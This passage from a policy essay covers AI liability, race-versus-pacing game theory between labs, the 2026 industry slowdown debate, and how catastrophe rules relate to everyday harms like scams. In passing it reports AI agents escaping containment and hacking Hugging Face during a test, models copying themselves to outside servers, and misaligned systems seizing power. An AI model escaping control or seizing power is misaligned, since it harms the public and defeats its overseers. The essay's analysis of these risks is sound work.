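| Alleged stalking with ChatGPT | A stranger | Yes, from the user's account | A lawsuit and a court order | One account stayed blocked |
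| Scams written with a chatbot | Strangers | Rarely | Little from victims | Developers ban accounts they find |

Whether the harm could be traced to the firm fits these cases better than whether the victim was a customer, but the cases differ in other ways too. Children and deaths attract far more attention than lost savings, and people can understand a shocking image without an expert to explain it. There are too few cases to tell how much each difference matters.

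A scam victim has almost none of these advantages. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company developed the system. If she did find out, she would have to show that the theft would have failed without the model, and the developer could point to the other tools the criminal used.

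She might also struggle to find a lawyer. If her award matched the average AI-related loss in the FBI's figures, a lawyer taking a third of it would earn about $13,000 for suing one of the world's richest companies. Thousands of victims could share the cost of a single case, but only if they could show that the same product had harmed them all. The eight states suing OpenAI don't have this cost problem, but the financial harm that Bernard and Hendrix single out in their complaints is poor tax advice, which hurts ChatGPT's own users.

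Developers act against fraud even without pressure from victims or courts. OpenAI banned the Cambodian scammers, and there is no sign that a victim or a court forced it to. Banning an account is cheap, and a company may do it out of conscience or to protect its reputation. But the victims could not make OpenAI do anything more expensive, such as checking users' identities before the scam began.

OpenAI also chose to publish the case, which is how outsiders know the gang used ChatGPT. Such reports help other companies and the police recognise the same methods. They could also give victims evidence they would otherwise lack to connect a loss to a particular model. If scam victims start to sue, the companies that publish the most about misuse may be the easiest to hold responsible.

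## Does competition make firms more or less careful about catastrophe?

Competition makes a firm less careful when being careful means losing its place to a rival. But a catastrophe could ruin every developer at once, so rivals also have a reason to slow down together. Recent economic models suggest that self-interest can lead firms to do this if the danger is high and they can see each other's progress. In 2026 many AI leaders and employees called for a joint slowdown, but the best-known delay since then has probably pushed back dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

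### The simple race

A firm that hurries gets the whole benefit of arriving first but shares the danger with everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and decides how much safety work to do, from none (0) to complete (1). Safety work slows a team down, so a team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

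The outcome depends on the number of teams n, the range of skill (from 0 to μ), and the enmity e between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, every team settles on a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, a team that cuts its safety level s by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. A win is worth s to the team, because it has value only if there is no disaster. The cut also loses the team half a point, because the extra risk matters to it only if it would have won anyway, which happens half the time. The gain and loss are equal at s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. That chance is 80% with five teams, and zero with two teams and half the enmity (e = 0.5).

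The teams in this model choose once and can't react to each other. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can adjust when a competitor changes its plans.

### When does slowing down together pay?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Speed ranges from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm that races for a year gains one unit of capability. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds this threshold. It can then strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

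| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂ | The two firms' capabilities | Equal at the start |
| X | The safety threshold | Equal to A₁ and A₂ at the start |
| g | How fast X rises, as a share of the firms' top speed | 0.6 |
| D | How far the leading firm's capability is above X | 0 at the start |
| λ | The hazard, or yearly rate of disaster, when D is above 0 | Varies |
| α | How fast a firm's profit grows from its own progress when it races | 20% a year |
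| β | How fast its profit shrinks from its rival's progress when the rival races | 10% a year |
| r | The rate at which firms discount future profit | 16% a year |

The numbers are invented. Firm 1's yearly profit is e^(αA₁ − βA₂), and firm 2's is the same with the capabilities swapped. (Here e is the usual mathematical constant, not enmity.)

If both firms pace, they move at speed g and stay exactly on the threshold. They face no danger, and their profits grow by g(α − β), or 6% a year. If both race, their profits grow by α − β, or 10% a year, but they may lose everything. Suppose for now that λ is constant above the threshold. The value of each path, as a multiple of current yearly profit, is then:

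pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much if the number it divides by is no larger than the one for racing. The discount rate r appears in both and cancels out, which leaves the condition:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

In the example, (1 − 0.6) × 0.10 = 0.04, or 4% a year. Racing adds four percentage points to profit growth, and a 4% hazard cancels that gain.

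The danger may also grow as capability moves further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore state the condition using the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the changing hazard. If the hazard started at zero and rose by half a percentage point each year of the race, the effective hazard in this example would be about 3.9%, just too low for pacing to be worthwhile.

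| Yearly hazard | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Is joint racing stable? | Is joint pacing stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 12.5 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 4% | 33% | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 6% | 45% | 8.3 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 63% | 6.3 | 10 | No | Yes |

(An outcome is stable here if neither firm would gain by changing course alone.)

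At a hazard of 2%, the firms race despite a nearly one-in-five chance of disaster within ten years. They count only their own lost profits, just as a judgment-proof firm ignores the harm it can't pay for. The public would want them to slow down at a much lower hazard. Faster safety research would help because firms would lose less profit by pacing. If g were 0.8, pacing would be more profitable than racing once the hazard reached 2%.

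Nobody knows the real hazard. Dario Amodei has estimated a 10% to 25% risk of catastrophe. If that estimate applied to the next five years (a period assumed here for illustration), the yearly hazard would be between 2.1% and 5.8%, so even his range would include values above and below the 4% threshold.

### Why both firms may race anyway

At a hazard of 6%, both firms would rather slow down together, but each may still race if it expects the other to. Suppose a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety for a year while its rival keeps racing. It avoids a 6% risk but gives up (1 − g)α, or about 8% of its future profit, so it does better to keep racing. If the rival slows too, the firm gets back (1 − g)β, or 4%, because the rival's progress no longer reduces its profit. Slowing down then costs the firm only 4%, which is less than the 6% risk it avoids, so it is worthwhile.

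If the two firms are exactly level, each has even less reason to slow down on its own, because its rival would move ahead and expose both to the danger anyway.

Racing remains stable until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 8% a year in the example. This limit can be much higher if profits depend heavily on being ahead. If α is 100% and β is 90%, the difference between them is still 10 points, so firms still do better by pacing together once the hazard exceeds 4% a year, but racing remains stable up to 40%.

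Between the two limits, pacing can hold without a contract or a regulator. A firm that breaks away gains no lasting lead, because its rival notices and starts racing too. Both are then worse off than if they had kept pacing, so neither has a reason to break away. Each firm needs confidence that the other will pace, and a way to check that it does.

### What if a firm can hide its progress?

Developers often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, so a firm that secretly races for L years builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

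Pacing can survive a longer lag when a lead is worth less. At a constant hazard of 6%, with α at 20% and β at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if the lag is longer than about 6.4 years. With α at 100% and β at 90%, a lag of a little over six months is enough. Secrecy is therefore most dangerous where customers quickly move to the best model.

This gives disclosure laws a purpose they lack in the simple race. A law that makes internal progress visible could help firms restrain each other, even if no official orders anyone to slow down. SB 53 does little to make progress visible to competitors, because its summaries about internal use are confidential. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR's, could shorten the lag. The evaluators would have to publish enough of their findings for a rival to notice cheating.

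In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information has the opposite effect. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know their own and each other's skill levels. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Because the teams choose only once, neither can use the information to detect cheating and respond.

Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits today's industry better, since developers keep revising their plans. But the older result could still apply near the end of the race. If a firm believed that the next model would decide the race permanently, learning that a rival was a month behind might make it hurry.

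### Three labs and a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. The relevant period runs from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching the end of this period early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

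Gan works out how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a lab accepted it. If one rule bound all three labs, the answer would be r, the monthly discount rate, because one of them would win the prize whatever the date. A lab deciding for itself demands much more:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only its own third of the hazard. The second term is the gain from taking the prize away from the other labs. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the two terms add up to about 8.3% a month, 33 times what the common rule requires.

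In this calculation, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Both racing figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. Gan set κ so that the labs would race at that speed, so the calculation can't show that real labs would race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

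If only one lab slows to the speed of the common rule, the others slow only a little, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction when the rule binds every lab. Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different answer mainly because their firms can see a broken pledge and respond, while Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole period.

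Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but didn't promise to limit their speed. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the labs didn't respond by racing faster.

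If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the race would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan warns that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals would also read what they publish.

### The assumptions that carry the results

Both models assume a disaster that ruins every firm in the industry. That assumption is plausible for a loss of control that spreads around the world, but less so for a large cyberattack traced to one developer, whose competitors might gain customers. In that case, a firm could protect itself by slowing down alone, though it would lose ground to its rivals.

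Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the firms agree about the danger. If one firm thinks the hazard is 6% and the other thinks it is 2%, the second will want to race. The first can't deter it by threatening to race too, so the more optimistic firm in effect determines how fast both go.

In their model, safety progress doesn't depend on what the firms build. Amodei doubts that this was true, at least in the past. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He thinks current models are a "gold mine" for such research, so extra time is now worth more.

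The largest gap in an agreement to slow down is probably the outsider who never joins. Suppose two American firms are nine months ahead of a Chinese developer. If they slow to 60% of top speed and the Chinese firm continues at full speed, it catches up in a little under two years. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is likely to be necessary.

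### Staff and executives ask to slow down

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling on the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Fudenberg and Koh put the number of signatories at 1,386. The statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The companies' situation resembles the 6% hazard case in the example, where firms would gain by slowing down together but not alone.

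Amodei followed on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face hack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

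He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to many of the competitors, had dissented two days earlier.

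The quick agreement is only weak evidence that the firms would like to slow down together. Endorsing an essay requires almost no sacrifice, so a firm that meant to keep racing might endorse it too.

Amodei also argues that competition can make firms more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is believable because AI companies compete hard for researchers. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and that take little time or money, since a rival is less likely to copy one that would set back its progress by months.

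### A six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he would extend the delay if necessary.

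The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests a much smaller effect. Lifland reports that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during that time, so the postponed training run can presumably start with better methods.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one's capabilities. Lifland expects this to matter more than the training delay, which happens only once, because it repeatedly slows AI's acceleration of its own development. If the company kept waiting as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

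Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay after such a public announcement. Either way, an effect of a few days is weak evidence about whether a firm can seriously restrain itself while its rivals keep going. The delay may still have helped security, its main purpose.

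### Subscribers sue over the slowdown

On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these chatbots in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. As Huamani reports, they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of September 12, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable.

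The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They also do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI, for example, was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped again.

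Subscribers would not necessarily lose from a common limit on research. Gan points out that it would free computing power for customers, who would get better service from existing models while they waited longer for new ones. Even if that trade left them worse off, they would also benefit from a lower chance of catastrophe.

Antitrust law generally prohibits agreements, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace without one, because each sees the other pacing. When racing and pacing are both stable, though, each firm needs a reason to expect the other to pace, and the obvious way to get one is to talk. Even if the lawsuit eventually fails, it makes talking riskier.

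Amodei had foreseen the problem, and wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they propose their own structure for safety talks. Letting the companies discuss safety and research speed, but not prices, would address only part of Hanley and Rao's suspicion, because limiting research also reduces the pressure to compete.

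### Do the leaders want protection from rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) writes that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", keeping competitors away from the companies already there. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

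Amodei's own wording partly supports the critics. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the leading firm would stay ahead if every firm slowed by the same proportion.

In these two models, whether regulation protects the leading lab depends on the rule. In Gan's model, a common limit on research leaves each lab's odds of winning unchanged. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the leader eventually gives up its lead, because it waits at the safety threshold while the follower races to catch up. A leader that wanted only protection would therefore prefer the common limit to pacing.

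Rules with high fixed costs protect large companies more directly. A $20 million audit would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.1% of its revenue, but would cost a start-up with $100 million in revenue 20%. The state laws largely avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies from the most demanding requirements.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation for years despite such accusations, and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Outsiders can check only some of that. A firm that fears both a catastrophe and its competitors would ask for a rule that slows everyone down, and so would a firm that fears only its competitors. Asking for the rule therefore doesn't show whether a firm fears a catastrophe. The better reply is that the rule would lower the risk in either case if it slowed dangerous work and somebody outside the industry enforced it.

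Karpf, for his part, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely. His objection is to letting the industry police itself.

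## Do rules aimed at catastrophe also reduce everyday harm?

Rules aimed at catastrophe reduce everyday harm when one safeguard stops both, as a good filter against hacking can. Many safeguards address only one, such as containing a model during tests (catastrophe) or banning scammers (everyday harm). Some critics argue that warnings about catastrophe draw effort away from the harm AI already does. Experiments suggest that the warnings don't make the public care less about present harms, but nobody has measured their effect on companies' budgets or legislatures' agendas.

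### Three positions and a fourth

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp make the fullest case that catastrophe is a distraction. They accept that long-term risks matter, and that work on near and distant dangers could in theory help each other. They think this stops happening when people multiply a tiny probability of extinction by an enormous number of future lives. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future unless humanity goes extinct, and a grant has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. The grant then saves 1,000 lives on average, more than a hospital that saves 500. With a large enough future population, this calculation can rank preventing extinction above reducing any present harm.

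This is a fair objection to that way of setting priorities, but the frontier AI laws don't depend on setting priorities that way. The disasters those laws cover would harm people alive today, which is reason enough to want to prevent them.

Müller and Spielkamp also point out that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). But a funder worried about extinction might otherwise have spent that money on preventing pandemics, so work on present harms didn't necessarily lose $336 million.

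Their colleague Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses the companies of causing the distraction on purpose in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, executives began warning of extinction. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning and praised the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. The order of events fits his theory, but ordinary lobbying could have produced the same result.

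Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is a good answer to the charge of a plot, but warnings can distract people just as much when they are sincere.

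In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that regulators need not choose between preventing catastrophe and reducing everyday harm, because both require overseeing AI from design through to changes made after release. Their best example is red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults. The same exercise can reveal that a model produces abuse, is easy to manipulate, or contains dangerous information. They also think the first law is the hardest to pass, since legislators can amend it later. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, for example, has tried to lower SB 53's threshold.

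The argument that rules aimed at catastrophe also reduce everyday harm works best for the broad oversight it was originally about. The state laws that followed are much narrower, so a company can obey them without doing the part of the work that would reduce everyday harm.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in the Washington University Law Review, argues that rare disasters need deliberate attention because markets and ordinary rules tend to miss them. He says that externalities make companies less cautious, and that lawmakers, like most people, overlook unlikely events. He wants regulators to give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits, and to try several approaches, since any one may fail. When the AI Act was still a proposal, Kolt complained that most European and American plans dealt with immediate risks. That complaint is now out of date, because three American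 states have laws aimed almost entirely at catastrophes.

Kolt's main example of the market's failure is an everyday harm. A coding assistant writes insecure software, which harms the people who later use it. Each of them loses a little, few can trace the loss to the assistant, and none loses enough to make suing worthwhile. Scam victims are in much the same position. So part of his case for rules on disasters also supports rules on small, scattered harms. Two of his points apply only to disasters: the damage may exceed what a company can pay, and people tend to ignore dangers they haven't seen.

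Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a fourth position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They think AI will transform society at a speed that depends more on people and organisations than on the models. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't rely on aligning the models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They also think institutions need serious reform and that resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, should become central.

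A hospital that can keep treating patients when its network is down is better prepared for an attack by a ransomware gang, a state's hackers or an escaped AI agent, whichever company made the model and even if its weights are open. Few other measures help with all three dangers. But the hospital, rather than the AI developer, pays for this resilience, and a backup system would be little help if humanity lost control of AI altogether.

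### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

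Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group.

| | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
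| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

(Significance here allows for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested.)

The headlines made people take extinction more seriously, but every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than extinction, and more likely to do so. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in May, which the June experiment didn't reproduce. June's published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely among the people who took part in June.

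This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people dismiss bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reading such headlines for years. Participants also gave ratings, so they could report being very worried about every risk at once.

Other research suggests that everyday harms are the better way to get people involved. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a March 2026 trial by the Social Change Lab in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. Reading about human extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly find that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners against catastrophe may need public anger about present harms more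 than they compete with it.

### Public concern doesn't set budgets

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats Hoes and Gilardi's study as having disproved the distraction claim, but the study disproves, at most, a claim about public opinion. People can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about fraud, but engineers have limited time, and work on a biology filter leaves them less of it for a fraud filter.

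A company's budget depends on sales, lawsuits and its managers' beliefs, and public concern affects the budget only through these. A legislature has a limited number of hearing days, and lobbyists, donors and party leaders compete to fill them. Von der Leyen could have lost interest in strict rules even while European voters remained as worried about bias as ever. To test whether attention to catastrophe distracts legislatures from present harms, researchers would have to compare what happened to bills on those harms in places where catastrophe was high on the agenda and in similar places where it wasn't. For companies, they would need staff numbers and spending by type of risk, which developers don't publish.

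Research is easier to track, because papers have named authors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences and finds that over 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as bias. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), based on 3,555 papers, identifies several problems that both fields work on. Because they work separately, the fields miss chances to help each other. This separation doesn't show that safety research drew people away from ethics, and if few researchers move between the fields, it may have drawn away only a few. The fields could still compete for the same grants.

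### Seven safeguards

How much rules aimed at catastrophe reduce everyday harm depends mostly on which safeguards they lead companies to adopt. The table gives a rough judgement of seven safeguards, because nobody has measured their effects side by side.

| Safeguard | Everyday misuse | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Yes, if they cover hacking or fraud | Yes | A little |
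| Customer checks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection of model weights | A little | Yes | Yes, if it also stops a model copying itself |
| Incident reports | Only with a low threshold | Yes, mostly after a first incident | Yes, if they include harmless escapes |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | For hacking, rarely for fraud | Yes, if the company acts on them | Yes, if the company acts on them |
| Alignment research | Could help or hurt | Could help or hurt | Yes |
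| Limits on internal use | No | A little, against insiders | Yes |

**Misuse filters** help with whatever they screen for. A filter that blocks questions about smallpox won't catch a romance scam, because the scammer's messages look like ordinary flirting. But a filter that blocks hacking code protects both small companies and power stations, because the same code may break into either one's servers. Filters do little about loss of control when the company itself switches them off, as OpenAI did for the test that led to the Hugging Face hack.

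**Customer checks** work against misuse on any scale. If the Cambodian scammers had had to prove who they were, some would have given up and others would have borrowed an identity or used a reseller. Anthropic already vets the organisations that use Mythos, but vetting every ChatGPT user would be far more expensive and put off honest people. The checks don't help when a company's own agents escape.

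Protecting the weights matters most for the strongest models, which a state might steal to use in an attack. A fraud gang has much less reason to steal weights when it can download a slightly weaker model for free. Good security may also stop a model from copying itself to outside servers, where its developer couldn't shut it down.

Incident reports can help with every kind of danger, but each reporting rule covers only the events it defines. SB 53's rule excludes scams and most cases where a model escapes control without causing harm, so developers report on scams only if they choose to.

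**Tests for dangerous abilities** reduce risk only if someone acts on the results. Testing a model's hacking ability is useful against both everyday and catastrophic misuse, while testing whether it can plan a biological attack is useful only against catastrophic misuse. Testing whether a model can write a convincing scam message has little point, since everyone knows it can. Some tests can also cause the danger they are meant to measure. The Hugging Face hack, for example, began during a test.

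**Limits on internal use** include restricting what a company's own AI agents may do and waiting before using a new model for research. These limits can prevent a loss of control or stop an employee from misusing a model. They don't protect scam victims, because scammers don't have access to unreleased models.

#### Can alignment make misuse worse?

Alignment research is the hardest of the seven to classify. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines an AI system as aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, and focuses mainly on future systems that surpass people at all or nearly all intellectual work. A misaligned system of that kind might seize power, because power is useful for almost any goal. But if researchers solve alignment, a would-be dictator could rely on such a system to carry out a plan, which he could not do with a misaligned one.

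They think this dilemma is avoidable in principle, because some alignment methods need not make misuse easier. But they argue that many current methods plausibly do, and that the same tradeoff may already exist in a milder form. For example, a gang that wants a model to keep up thousands of fake romances needs one that follows instructions reliably and stays in character.

Whether alignment training reduces misuse depends on whose wishes the model learns to follow. Training a model to obey every user helps a criminal gang. Developers can instead train it to refuse to harm others. When Claude refuses an openly malicious request, for example, it follows its developer's wishes rather than the user's. Such training reduces misuse, but it works less well when users hide their purpose. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that alignment needs help from other measures, including techniques for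 controlling AI systems and, especially, good governance.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) is more hopeful about the overlap. It recommends spending most effort on urgent risks and suggests that studying misalignment in today's models may give clues about later ones. That suggestion seems right, but the case for leaving the larger danger for later is much weaker now, because it assumed that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, and AI now helps to build its successors.

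### A law that scammers never trigger

A developer could comply fully with SB 53 even if its model wrote every message for the Chinese dating apps, because the law doesn't require developers to look for such users or report them.

*Testimony* (2026), written for a New York Senate hearing in January, agrees that the state must regulate disaster risks but objects that the high threshold in its original bill leaves out harms that people already suffer. The paper proposes to define high risk by how a system is used and whom it affects, instead of by its training cost, and to ban AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

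A law about catastrophes is the wrong tool for most fraud, wherever its threshold is set. If SB 53 covered a single death or serious injury, as Bauer-Kahan proposes, it would still miss nearly every scam, because scams take money and rarely injure anyone physically. If it also covered losses as small as the average in the FBI's AI-related complaints, the Office of Emergency Services could receive thousands of reports a year about crimes it has no power to investigate.

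### Good at one and bad at the other

A company can also respond well to pressure over misuse and still neglect loss of control. OpenAI published its account of the Cambodian scam ring in the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face. The work that caught the scammers did not affect the security of the test environment.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to June 3. They credited OpenAI with regularly reporting how it disrupts malicious use, but advised it to evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is widely used within the company, rather than afterwards.

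The panel gave separate grades for current harms and for existential safety, which concerns dangers to humanity as a whole. Anthropic got a B− for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, and OpenAI got a C and a D+. Two Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, each got a C− and an F. No company did better on existential safety than on current harms, and xAI and Mistral failed both.

Stronger reasons for companies to deal with present harms would explain this, but there are other explanations. Existential safety may be harder to do well on, because nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people. The institute may also have chosen strict standards for existential safety, since it has campaigned about extinction since at least 2023, when it published an open letter calling for a pause. "Current harms" is also broader than everyday misuse, as the reviewers included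 the companies' turn to military work as an emerging harm.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, from the research group AI Now Institute, argues that governments and companies use talk of existential risk and an arms race to justify rushing military AI into service below the usual safety standards. If this is right, such talk adds to present harm as well as distracting from it.

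### When the two aims compete

Efforts to prevent catastrophe and everyday harm support each other most in hacking. The criminals who stole customer data from a software company need many of the same skills as a group that wants to shut down a power grid, and a developer can look for both with the same filters, logs and investigators. Frequent small attacks also give those investigators practice and help them notice quickly when a filter has stopped working.

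Preventing catastrophe and preventing everyday harm compete for resources when a safeguard serves only one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 safety staff. Forty work on hacking filters and account monitoring, which help with both, 30 work on fraud, and 30 work on containing the company's own agents. Scam victims start to win lawsuits, so the company moves 20 people from containment to fraud. Everyday harm falls, but the chance of losing control of a model rises. A strict law on containment could lead the company to move 20 people from fraud to containment instead. If the company hires 20 more people, it can expand one team without shrinking the other.

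Large developers can easily afford 20 more salaries, so money shouldn't force this choice on them. Experienced security engineers are harder to get, and management attention is harder still. Competition for both is likely to be greatest just after a scandal, when everyone who could work on the next problem is still responding to the scandal.

Concern about scams or deepfakes can help pass a broad bill that also covers catastrophes. But a legislature that has passed a catastrophe law may feel that it has dealt with AI, and may do nothing more for scam victims. It could also address everyday harms and neglect catastrophes, particularly if voters care much more about present harms, as the surveys suggest. The worst outcome for scam victims would be a federal catastrophe law that also cancelled state laws on everyday harm, because they would lose protection they already had.

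## Which rules would make firms bear the cost of catastrophic risk?

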